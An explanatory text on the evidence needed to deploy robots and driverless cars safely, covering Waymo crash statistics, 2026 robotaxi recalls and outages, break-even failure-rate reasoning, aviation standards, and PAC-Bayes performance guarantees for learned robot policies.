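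That is the most favourable case, since a car as safe as a human driver would probably kill someone within that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to measure the death rate to within 20%. The estimate would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

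Common events take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so under two million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Showing a lower rate of reported injuries would take about four million miles without one.

### Fifty million miles without a driver

At the time of Kalra and Paddock's paper, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to draw any conclusion about injuries. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

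The most careful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

Crashes were difficult to count consistently because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from all driverless-car companies. They removed duplicates, incidents that happened during manual driving or on private property, and incidents that weren't really crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159,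 of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The table compares those 64 crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
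| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known injury, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the comparison rate of 1.49.

Some rows support much firmer conclusions than others. The exact method for counts per mile gives a 95% interval for San Francisco of roughly 1.0 to 2.3 crashes per million miles, which only just excludes the human rate of 2.40. Austin had two crashes, which are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so they are very weak evidence that Waymo did worse than human drivers there. Precision also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and the interval excludes equal rates. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this estimate is based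 on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

Some features of the comparison favour Waymo. Nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, whereas Waymo served only parts of them. But counting every "maybe" as a crash worked against the company. The judgement about calling the police is subjective, though earlier studies that used other methods, including insurance claims, reached similar results.

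### The first 271 million miles

Waymo's own data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in the same four areas and Atlanta. There were 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. The airbag comparison helps address the objection about empty cars, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

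Both injury rates are more than twice as high as those in the IIHS study because Waymo counts every crash with a reported injury, adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers never report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The percentage reduction is still almost the same. Waymo has an interest in a flattering benchmark, so the agreement with an outside study is important, but both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplied and crashes that companies reported.

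Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than expected at the human benchmark rate, a difference of 55 crashes. The page gives a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where Waymo had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. But only 1.9 were expected over that distance, and human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, since about ten were expected there.

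These miles meet some of the conditions for a valid test better than a laboratory trial would. Nobody chose the routes to make the cars look good, and the miles come mostly from the trips of a working taxi service, so they should resemble its next trips in the same streets. But the cars' software changed repeatedly over the period, and Waymo pools all versions to have enough data. The record therefore covers a series of policies, and a new release could be worse than the average of its predecessors without changing the total much at first. The miles are also not fully independent, because one software fault can affect every car in the fleet on the same day.

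### Deaths, freeways and the sixth city

The evidence is now strong that Waymo's cars have had fewer ordinary crashes, injury crashes and airbag crashes than the average human driver on the city streets they serve. Human drivers would be expected to have hundreds of these crashes over the same distance, so chance can't explain reductions of this size. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a few million miles are enough to assess common crashes. Their warning was about evidence gathered before release, but Waymo's cars drove almost all of these miles after release, when the public was already sharing the road with them.

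The evidence on deaths is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so only about one would be expected over that distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six at the same rate. If that rate applies to the later miles, zero or one fatal crash would be significantly better than human drivers at 95% confidence, but two would not. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage still too small for a comparison.

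Neither comparison covers freeways, so a low crash rate on city streets gave no assurance about them. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had driven into a closed construction zone.

New cities raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts service later, or to other companies. Most other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

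When predicting results in a new city, the relevant sample size may be the number of cities tested rather than the number of miles driven. Waymo's injury rate was well below the benchmark in all five areas on its data page. If those five had been drawn at random from all American cities, the results would show with 95% confidence only that the cars would do better than human drivers in at least 55% of cities. But Waymo chose them, and none gets much snow.

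## Why costly failures demand stronger evidence

Even if a parcel robot and a driverless taxi had identical test records, it could make sense to release the robot but not the taxi, because a failure by the taxi could do more harm.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a successful run brings a benefit b, a failed run causes a loss L, and the policy fails with probability p. The average gain per run is

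$$(1-p)\,b - p\,L, \qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad p < \frac{b}{b+L}.$$

Suppose a robot earns $10 for each parcel it delivers and loses $10 for each one it drops. It breaks even if it drops half its parcels, and still makes $2 per run on average if it drops 40%. If each failure instead causes a serious injury, which we value at $10 million, the break-even failure rate falls to 10/10,000,010, or just under one in a million. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs would earn almost $10 per run on average in the first case and lose about $9,990 per run in the second.

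The $10 million figure is only an illustration, and many people object to putting any price on an injury, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact amount. When L is much larger than b, doubling L halves the acceptable failure rate, a small change compared with the gap between one half and one in a million.

### Whether high stakes require a proof

Under the formula, a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome, needs only an estimate of p. If the best estimate is one in two million, the run is worth making, even without a proof or a confidence level. So the formula doesn't directly support the claim that good test results are never enough when a failure could cripple someone.

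The difficulty is in getting such a low estimate from test runs. Suppose that before testing, the decision-maker considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after seeing them the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After twenty clean runs, the estimated failure rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. That is low enough for parcels, but with $10 million at stake it means an average loss of about $455,000 per run. After n clean runs the estimate is 1/(n + 2), which falls below the break-even rate once n reaches L/b, the loss divided by the benefit. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below break-even takes about three times as many clean runs, as the table shows.

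| Loss per failure (benefit $10) | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs for a low enough estimate | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 101 | 100 | 302 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Dropping the confidence requirement therefore cuts the testing by two thirds, but a million failure-free runs is still far more than most robot developers can manage.

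A uniform prior is also a strange place to start for a machine that engineers have spent years improving, since it treats a 90% failure rate as being as plausible as a 1% rate. Suppose instead that engineers have proved that a drone can't crash if certain assumptions about its sensors and the wind hold, and that they give even odds that the assumptions do hold. If the assumptions fail, they know nothing about the failure rate and use the uniform prior. After n clean runs, the chance that the assumptions are false has fallen from 1/2 to 1/(n + 2), and the expected failure rate if they are false is also 1/(n + 2). The overall estimate is the product,

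$$\frac{1}{(n+2)^2},$$

which drops below one in a million after about a thousand clean runs instead of a million.

The even odds have to come from knowledge outside the thousand runs, such as the physics of braking, the record of similar machines, or a proof together with reasons to believe its assumptions. The runs also have to test the assumptions, because a thousand flights in still air would provide very little evidence about flight in wind. So high stakes favour guarantees, but as one of several sources of outside knowledge.

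A guarantee can also be too weak for the stakes. A guarantee of at most 5% failures, with 99% confidence, doesn't help a buyer who breaks even at one failure in a million runs. Even a bound of one in two million may not be enough at that confidence level. If the buyer loosely treats the remaining 1% (δ) as the chance that the bound is false, and expects one failure in a thousand runs in that case, this alone adds one in 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, which is ten times the break-even rate. Higher stakes therefore require a smaller δ as well as a tighter bound.

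### Irreversible harm, consent and accountability

Besides the average outcome, one reason to want guarantees is that some harm is irreversible. A company that drops too many parcels can pay for them and correct the policy, as trial and error requires, but compensation can't restore an injured person's lost leg. When harm is irreversible and better evidence is likely to arrive soon, waiting for it can be worth more than a run that just beats break-even, even to a risk-neutral decision-maker. However, waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, because human drivers kill people in the meantime.

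The break-even formula also adds up benefits and losses as if they fell on the same person. The passenger who gains $10 from a taxi ride chose to take it, but a cyclist beside the taxi didn't choose the risk. Neither a lower average crash rate nor a guarantee about the average settles this objection, since a car could be much safer for passengers and slightly more dangerous for cyclists. A developer would need evidence about cyclists in particular.

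Accountability is a more practical reason to want a guarantee. A guarantee lists its assumptions, so after an accident an investigator can check whether the proof was wrong, a sensor was out of calibration, or the operator sent the robot somewhere the assumptions didn't cover. A record of runs without failures gives the investigator fewer specific things to check. But accountability doesn't strictly require proofs, since American law already makes vehicle manufacturers report and remedy safety defects, whatever evidence they had at release.

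These reasons support a stricter threshold than break-even, or at least an independent check, but none of them shows that the evidence must be a theorem.

### No way to take back a movement

Robots that move among people raise all of these concerns. A car can't undo a movement the way an agent can restart a video game level after failing. In January 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*, Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries. If Waymo's account is right, the car reacted but was already too close and moving too fast to stop in time.

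The problem grows when many machines run the same software. If one car in a robotaxi fleet can't handle a situation, the others probably can't either, whereas human drivers make different mistakes because each learned to drive separately.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,488, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, breaks down one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, four or five cars stop on a typical day, and a few recovery crews can deal with them. If a shared fault causes them, all 4,488 cars stop on the same day, about once every thousand days. The average number of stopped cars is the same, but the shared fault does more harm, because thousands of cars stopping at once can block ambulances and overwhelm the people who answer emergency calls. A risk-neutral decision-maker who only adds up stopped cars would miss this difference, since the harm grows faster than the number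 of cars.

### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. That share can be small when a recall concerns a badly made part, but these vehicles all had the same software.

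Because the cars share one piece of software, a fix can also reach them all quickly. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all its cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This required knowing when to expect flooding, but in May a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip in which a taxi got stuck in water three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main, which no weather service predicts. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets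 and caused traffic jams.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after a single event. On June 20, an empty Zoox car drove into smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had yet marked off with cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote worker guided it out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles, again with an estimated 100% affected. Zoox found no similar event in its records and had new software in every car by July 15. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

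In June, Waymo reported a defect that could make its cars enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall appears to cover the whole fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and had taken its cars off freeways nationwide, after California barred them from its own.

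A software fix can also fail across a whole fleet. NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The companies reported no injuries from the floods, the smoke or the closed lanes. People drive into floods too, and the recall reports don't compare how often. Robotaxis also combine learned components with maps and hand-written rules, so the faults may not lie in a learned policy. The cases do show that a fleet with a good overall record can have a defect in every car, and that the company may learn of it only when a car reaches a street that exposes it. Cars are likely to encounter more such streets as fleets expand.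 By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where they kept running into situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### When stopping is the failure

A robot can put people in danger by stopping. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and that their passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries and blamed a system malfunction. Caixin Global (2026) also reported minor collisions, and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure that triggered the cars' safety stops.

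A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more detailed explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Several other drivers then rear-ended them, and one passenger was stuck on a viaduct for almost two hours. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu still hadn't published the cause when it cautiously restarted service in some of Wuhan's suburbs in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

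The car should stop if q, the chance that driving on causes a serious injury, is greater than c/L, where c is the expected cost of stopping and L is the loss from such an injury. Suppose L is $10 million. On a quiet street, stopping might cost $10 in lost time, so the car should stop if q is above one in a million. On a ring road, stopping might itself carry a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious injury, which makes c about $1,000. The car should then keep going, at least to the next exit, unless q is above one in 10,000. Using the quiet-street threshold on the ring road would make the car more dangerous, even though the threshold looks more cautious, because the car would sometimes stop when driving on was safer.

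A robot that never moves satisfies the guarantee "the robot will not drive into anything". A useful specification therefore also has to cover where the robot may stop and what happens to the people around it when it does.

The stoppage also affected other companies. China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, which prevented firms from adding cars or entering new cities (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Authorisations resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft mandatory Chinese standard now requires a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its on-board system.

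### Standards for aircraft and cars

Aviation has the most developed rules for rare and costly failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all airplanes of that type. The guidance allows less severe failures to happen more often, as in the break-even formula.

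"Extremely improbable" usually means no more than one in a billion per flight hour, which Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives as the upper limit under the European rules. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion.

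A target of one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours is much stricter than break-even. If an airplane carries 200 people and each life is valued at $10 million, a fatal accident would cost $2 billion. The expected loss at the target rate is therefore $200 per flight hour, or $1 per passenger. If money were the only consideration, most passengers would probably accept a much higher risk to reach their destination. The stricter target makes more sense because passengers can't inspect the airplane and a crash can't be undone.

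Manufacturers can't use test flights to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so they have to argue mostly from the design. The FAA tells them to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the result isn't catastrophic. They can add backups and keep systems apart so that one failure doesn't cause another. But multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two flight computers ran the same software and crashed on the same input, that would count as one failure.

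For complex systems, manufacturers also use what the FAA calls development assurance, which means planned checks to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Numerical estimates supplement engineering judgement but don't replace it. Development assurance is hard to apply to a learned policy because a neural network with a million adjustable parameters has no readable design where an engineer could trace each requirement.

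American road rules have no equivalent target for driverless cars. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the federal safety standards mostly assume a human driver. In 2026, NHTSA began work on what it calls the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for these standards. It also announces the first update to the agency's technical guidance since 2017, which will cover remote assistance and encounters with emergency workers. The agency hopes to finish the standards before the current presidential term ends, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

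NHTSA's plan so far is to identify "behavioral competencies" that a vehicle would have to demonstrate, according to its regulatory agenda as quoted by the law firm Sidley. This would resemble a driving test more than aviation's billion-hour target. The list can include hazards such as floods and smoke once someone has thought of them, and events in 2026 have suggested several. But passing such a test can't show that a vehicle's failure rate is very low, or that it can handle situations missing from the list.

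### The cost of waiting

Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy automated vehicles, the Congressional Research Service reports. The case against waiting starts from a flaw in the break-even formula, which compares making a run with staying at home. Most people who don't take a robotaxi make the same trip with a human driver. If that driver fails with probability h, and the benefit and loss are the same, the robotaxi is the better choice when

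$$(1-p)\,b - p\,L > (1-h)\,b - h\,L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < h.$$

The threshold is now the human failure rate, which can be higher than the original threshold. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, or roughly two per million ten-mile trips. If a trip brings $10 of benefit and such a crash causes a $10 million loss, an ordinary human-driven trip would fail the one-in-a-million test.

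If a self-driving car is already safer than human drivers, keeping it off the road leads to more crashes. By Waymo's figures, if a regulator had kept its cars parked until somebody proved them safe, there would have been about 55 more crashes with serious injury or death.

This is a strong argument, but it relies on hindsight. Before release, nobody knew whether the cars were safer, and test-driving couldn't have settled the question. A different company's cars might be less safe than human drivers, and releasing them early would then lead to more deaths.

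A limited release is one way to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a regulator gives even odds that a new car halves or doubles the human rate of serious crashes. Releasing it everywhere permanently would be a bad bet, because the expected rate is 25% above the human one. But over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes, while the new car would have about 5 if it halves the rate and about 21 if it doubles it, so a trial of that length would very probably show which is true. A worse car would cause about 11 extra serious crashes before the regulator stopped the trial, whereas a better one would prevent about 107 over the next billion miles.

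The extra crashes in a failed trial would still hurt people, many of whom never agreed to take part. Keeping the first fleet small limits the number of crashes, and evidence from outside the trial can make failure less likely. NHTSA's temporary exemption for Zoox sets a similar limit. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and the agency can adapt its oversight as the technology develops.

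## Bounds on average performance in new environments

To get a bound from test runs, a tester has to set aside environments not used in training. Environments can take a lot of work to produce, since somebody may have to scan a building or measure an object for each one, so it would be useful to get a bound from the training environments themselves. But training has fitted the policy to those environments, so its average cost there underestimates its average cost in new ones. A PAC-Bayes bound corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with how much the training data changed the policy.

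In 2018, Majumdar and Goldstein presented PAC-Bayes control, a method for applying such bounds to robots. Majumdar and colleagues extended it in 2020.

### From photographs to rooms

PAC-Bayes bounds come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. An image classifier, for example, assigns a label to a photograph, and a loss records whether the label is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues noticed that a robot's policy fits the same description if the environment is the input, the whole rollout is the output, and the cost is the loss. The theorems carry over because their proofs don't depend on the inputs being photographs.

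The designer needs independent draws from D, a cost between 0 and 1, and a way, usually a simulator, to measure any candidate policy's cost in each training environment.

The method uses a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing the training environments, the designer chooses a prior, P₀, over the policies that training might produce. Training then produces a posterior, P, which favours policies that did well. At the start of each run, the robot draws a policy at random from P and keeps it until the run ends. The bound holds even if the prior doesn't reflect anyone's real beliefs, though a badly chosen prior makes it weak.

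Let Ĉ(P) be the average cost in the N training environments when the robot draws its policies from P, and let C_D(P) be the expected cost in new environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, every posterior P satisfies

$$C_D(P) \;\le\; \hat{C}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution. For a finite list of policies it is

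$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_{j} P(\pi_j)\,\ln\frac{P(\pi_j)}{P_0(\pi_j)},$$

which is zero if training changed nothing. The logarithm with δ is the price of confidence, and it is low: going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 2.3 to the numerator. Because N is in the denominator, the added term shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many environments.

The bound holds for every posterior at once, so the designer can try as many as they like on the same training environments and still use the bound for the one they choose.

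### Fifty candidate policies

Suppose a designer has 50 candidate policies, gives each a prior probability of 1/50, and after training puts all the weight on one of them. The KL divergence is then ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ = 0.01 and 100 training environments, the other logarithm is ln 2,000, or 7.6, and the added term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.9 + 7.6}{200}} \approx 0.24.$$

If the chosen policy failed in 8% of the training environments, it will fail in at most 32% of new ones on average, with 99% confidence. With 10,000 training environments, the term added to the training failure rate is 0.026, so the limit falls to 10.6%.

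Dividing δ by 50 to allow for 50 candidate policies makes the same correction, because ln(50/δ) is ln 50 + ln(1/δ). The PAC-Bayes bound is more flexible, however. A designer who expects one policy to do best can give it half of the prior probability. Choosing that policy then gives a KL divergence between posterior and prior of ln 2, or 0.7, instead of ln 50, or 3.9. If the prior is uniform and ten policies do equally well, the posterior can spread its weight evenly over them, which lowers the divergence to ln 5, or 1.6.

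The bound also works when there are infinitely many candidates, as with a neural network whose weights can take any value. A common choice is to give each weight a bell curve. If prior and posterior use bell curves of the same width σ, and training moves the centre of the i-th curve by Δᵢ, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Moving ten weights by one σ each adds 5 to the KL divergence from the prior, which is small enough for a useful bound. The Delft drone's network has 1.1 million weights, and moving each by a tenth of σ would add 5,500. With 1,000 training environments, the bound's added term would then be about 1.7, and since no failure rate can exceed 1, the bound would be vacuous. Wider bell curves would reduce the divergence from each move, but the robot would then draw its weights with more random noise and probably fly worse. Good bounds for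 large networks therefore depend on finding a prior that is already close to a good policy.

### Why the bound holds

Take a single policy π that the designer chose before seeing any training environments. Its average cost Ĉ(π) is unlikely to be far from its expected cost C_D(π). A convenient measure of the distance between two such numbers is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

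$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

A known theorem states that the exponential of N · kl(Ĉ(π)‖C_D(π)), averaged over training sets drawn from D, is at most 2√N. A misleading training set makes this exponential very large, so the average can stay within this bound only if misleading sets are very rare.

The bound of 2√N still holds after also averaging over policies drawn from the prior P₀, because the designer chose P₀ without looking at the training environments, so the two averages can be taken in either order. The proof would fail at this step if the designer had tuned the prior to those environments. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the average over the prior is at most 2√N/δ.

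The robot draws its policies from P, not P₀, so the proof has to replace one with the other. For any function f of the policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}[f(\pi)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P_0}\big[e^{f(\pi)}\big].$$

In other words, P can concentrate on policies where f is large only by moving away from P₀, and this increases the KL divergence. Here f is N · kl(Ĉ(π)‖C_D(π)), so the policies where f is large are those whose training results are most misleading. The inequality is true for every P, however the designer found it. Since the coin divergence is convex, its value for the averaged costs is no larger than its average value, so

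$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{C}(P)\,\|\,C_D(P)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{N}.$$

Finally, kl(p‖q) is always at least 2(p − q)², and substituting this gives the square-root form of the bound.

### A tighter form for rare failures

The final substitution makes the bound simpler but looser, especially when failures are rare. Majumdar and colleagues omit it for their reported guarantees. Instead, they numerically find the largest q for which kl(Ĉ(P)‖q) stays within the limit. This q, called the KL inverse, is the bound. The table compares the two forms for the example with 50 candidates.

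| Training environments | Failures in training | Square-root form | KL-inverse form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 32% | 27% |
| 100 | none | 24% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | none | 2.6% | 0.14% |

When the policy never fails in training, the KL-inverse bound shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N, much like a bound from clean test runs.

### Training to lower the bound

The designer knows everything on the right-hand side of the bound, so training can minimise it directly. Minimising only the training cost would encourage overfitting. The square-root term counteracts this by penalising posteriors far from the prior, so moving further from the prior improves the bound only if it lowers the training cost by more than it raises the penalty.

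With a finite list of policies, the designer simulates each policy in each training environment and records the costs in a table. The designer then finds the best P by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, in which any local minimum is global. Standard software solves each one in a fraction of a second.

Neural networks need gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the bound. This doesn't work with a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether the robot crashes. During training, Majumdar and colleagues therefore replace this cost with a smooth substitute, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. They calculate the final bound with the real cost, so the guarantee remains valid even if a poor substitute makes it weaker. They also can't average over infinitely many policies exactly, so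 they draw a large sample from P and set aside a tenth of δ to cover the sampling error.

### Obstacles in simulation

The main experiment used a simulated wheeled robot in a walled area ten metres across with 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The robot drove at a constant 2.5 metres per second, measured distances along 20 rays, and turned away from whatever was close. The 50 candidate policies differed in how sharply they turned and how much weight they gave to obstacles off to the side. A run counted as a failure if the robot hit something within five seconds.

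Majumdar and colleagues trained on different numbers of courses and calculated each bound at 99% confidence. They checked the bounds against failure rates estimated on 100,000 new courses.

| Training courses | Bound on failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The robot trained on 10,000 courses was hardly better than the one trained on 100. The extra courses mainly tightened the bound, from twice the true rate to within 1.3 percentage points of it.

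The first row also shows why a training average needs a correction. The formula implies that the robot failed in at most about 5% of those 100 training courses, well below its true failure rate of 8.7%.

Another version replaced the 50 candidates with a continuous range of policies described by ten numbers. After training on 100 courses, this robot succeeded in 92.5% of new ones, slightly more than the 91.3% for the robot with 50 candidates, but its guarantee was lower, at 77.6% compared with 82.2%. The larger choice of policies seems to have slightly improved the robot's performance while weakening the guarantee, so choosing by guarantee alone would have meant picking the robot that did slightly worse on new courses.

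### A real drone and a robot arm

Majumdar and colleagues ran a hardware test with the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone with wings and four rotors. They chose among 100 policies using 1,000 simulated courses, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% with 99% confidence. (Princeton Engineering's press release, *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory*, gives 88.4%.) The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials flying through a netted area with large cardboard cylinders.

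This result agrees with the guarantee but only weakly confirms it. Eighteen successes in 20 trials show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 72%. The theorem also applies only to new courses from the simulator that produced the training courses, not to a netted hall. The drone had no sensor for detecting obstacles, so the laboratory's motion-tracking cameras located the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a distance sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested whether the simulated flight behaviour was realistic, but not whether the drone could cope with sensor errors.

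In the third task, grasping, a neural network used images from a depth camera to choose where a simulated arm should grip an object. The objects came from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 digital models. After training on 2,000 objects, the arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. A network of the same design trained without the penalty lifted about 78%. The penalty may therefore have improved actual performance as well as making a guarantee possible, but the difference is small and comes from a single comparison.

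### Better priors

The priors in these experiments were simple. For the arm, the prior amounted to gripping objects near the middle. The same group later obtained stronger guarantees, mostly by starting from better priors.

The prior can be learned from people. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, recorded a person controlling a simulated arm and trained a network to imitate the different ways the person gripped mugs. Ten of the network's inputs selected the style of grip. The second stage of training kept the network fixed and changed only the distribution of those ten inputs, so the KL divergence could stay small even though the network was large.

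With imitation alone, the robot lifted 83.3% of new mugs. After the second stage, which used 500 new training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% and the measured rate was 98.4%. A real arm then lifted 74 of 75 mugs in three rounds of 25. For a simulated robot that had to drive around furniture using only its camera, the guaranteed success rate was 74.1% and the measured rate was 79.9%.

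Pushing boxes across a table went less well on real hardware. The guaranteed success rate for the easier version of the task was 88.8%, but the real arm achieved 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3% in three rounds of 15 boxes each. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms caused the shortfall, but with so few boxes, it could also be due to chance.

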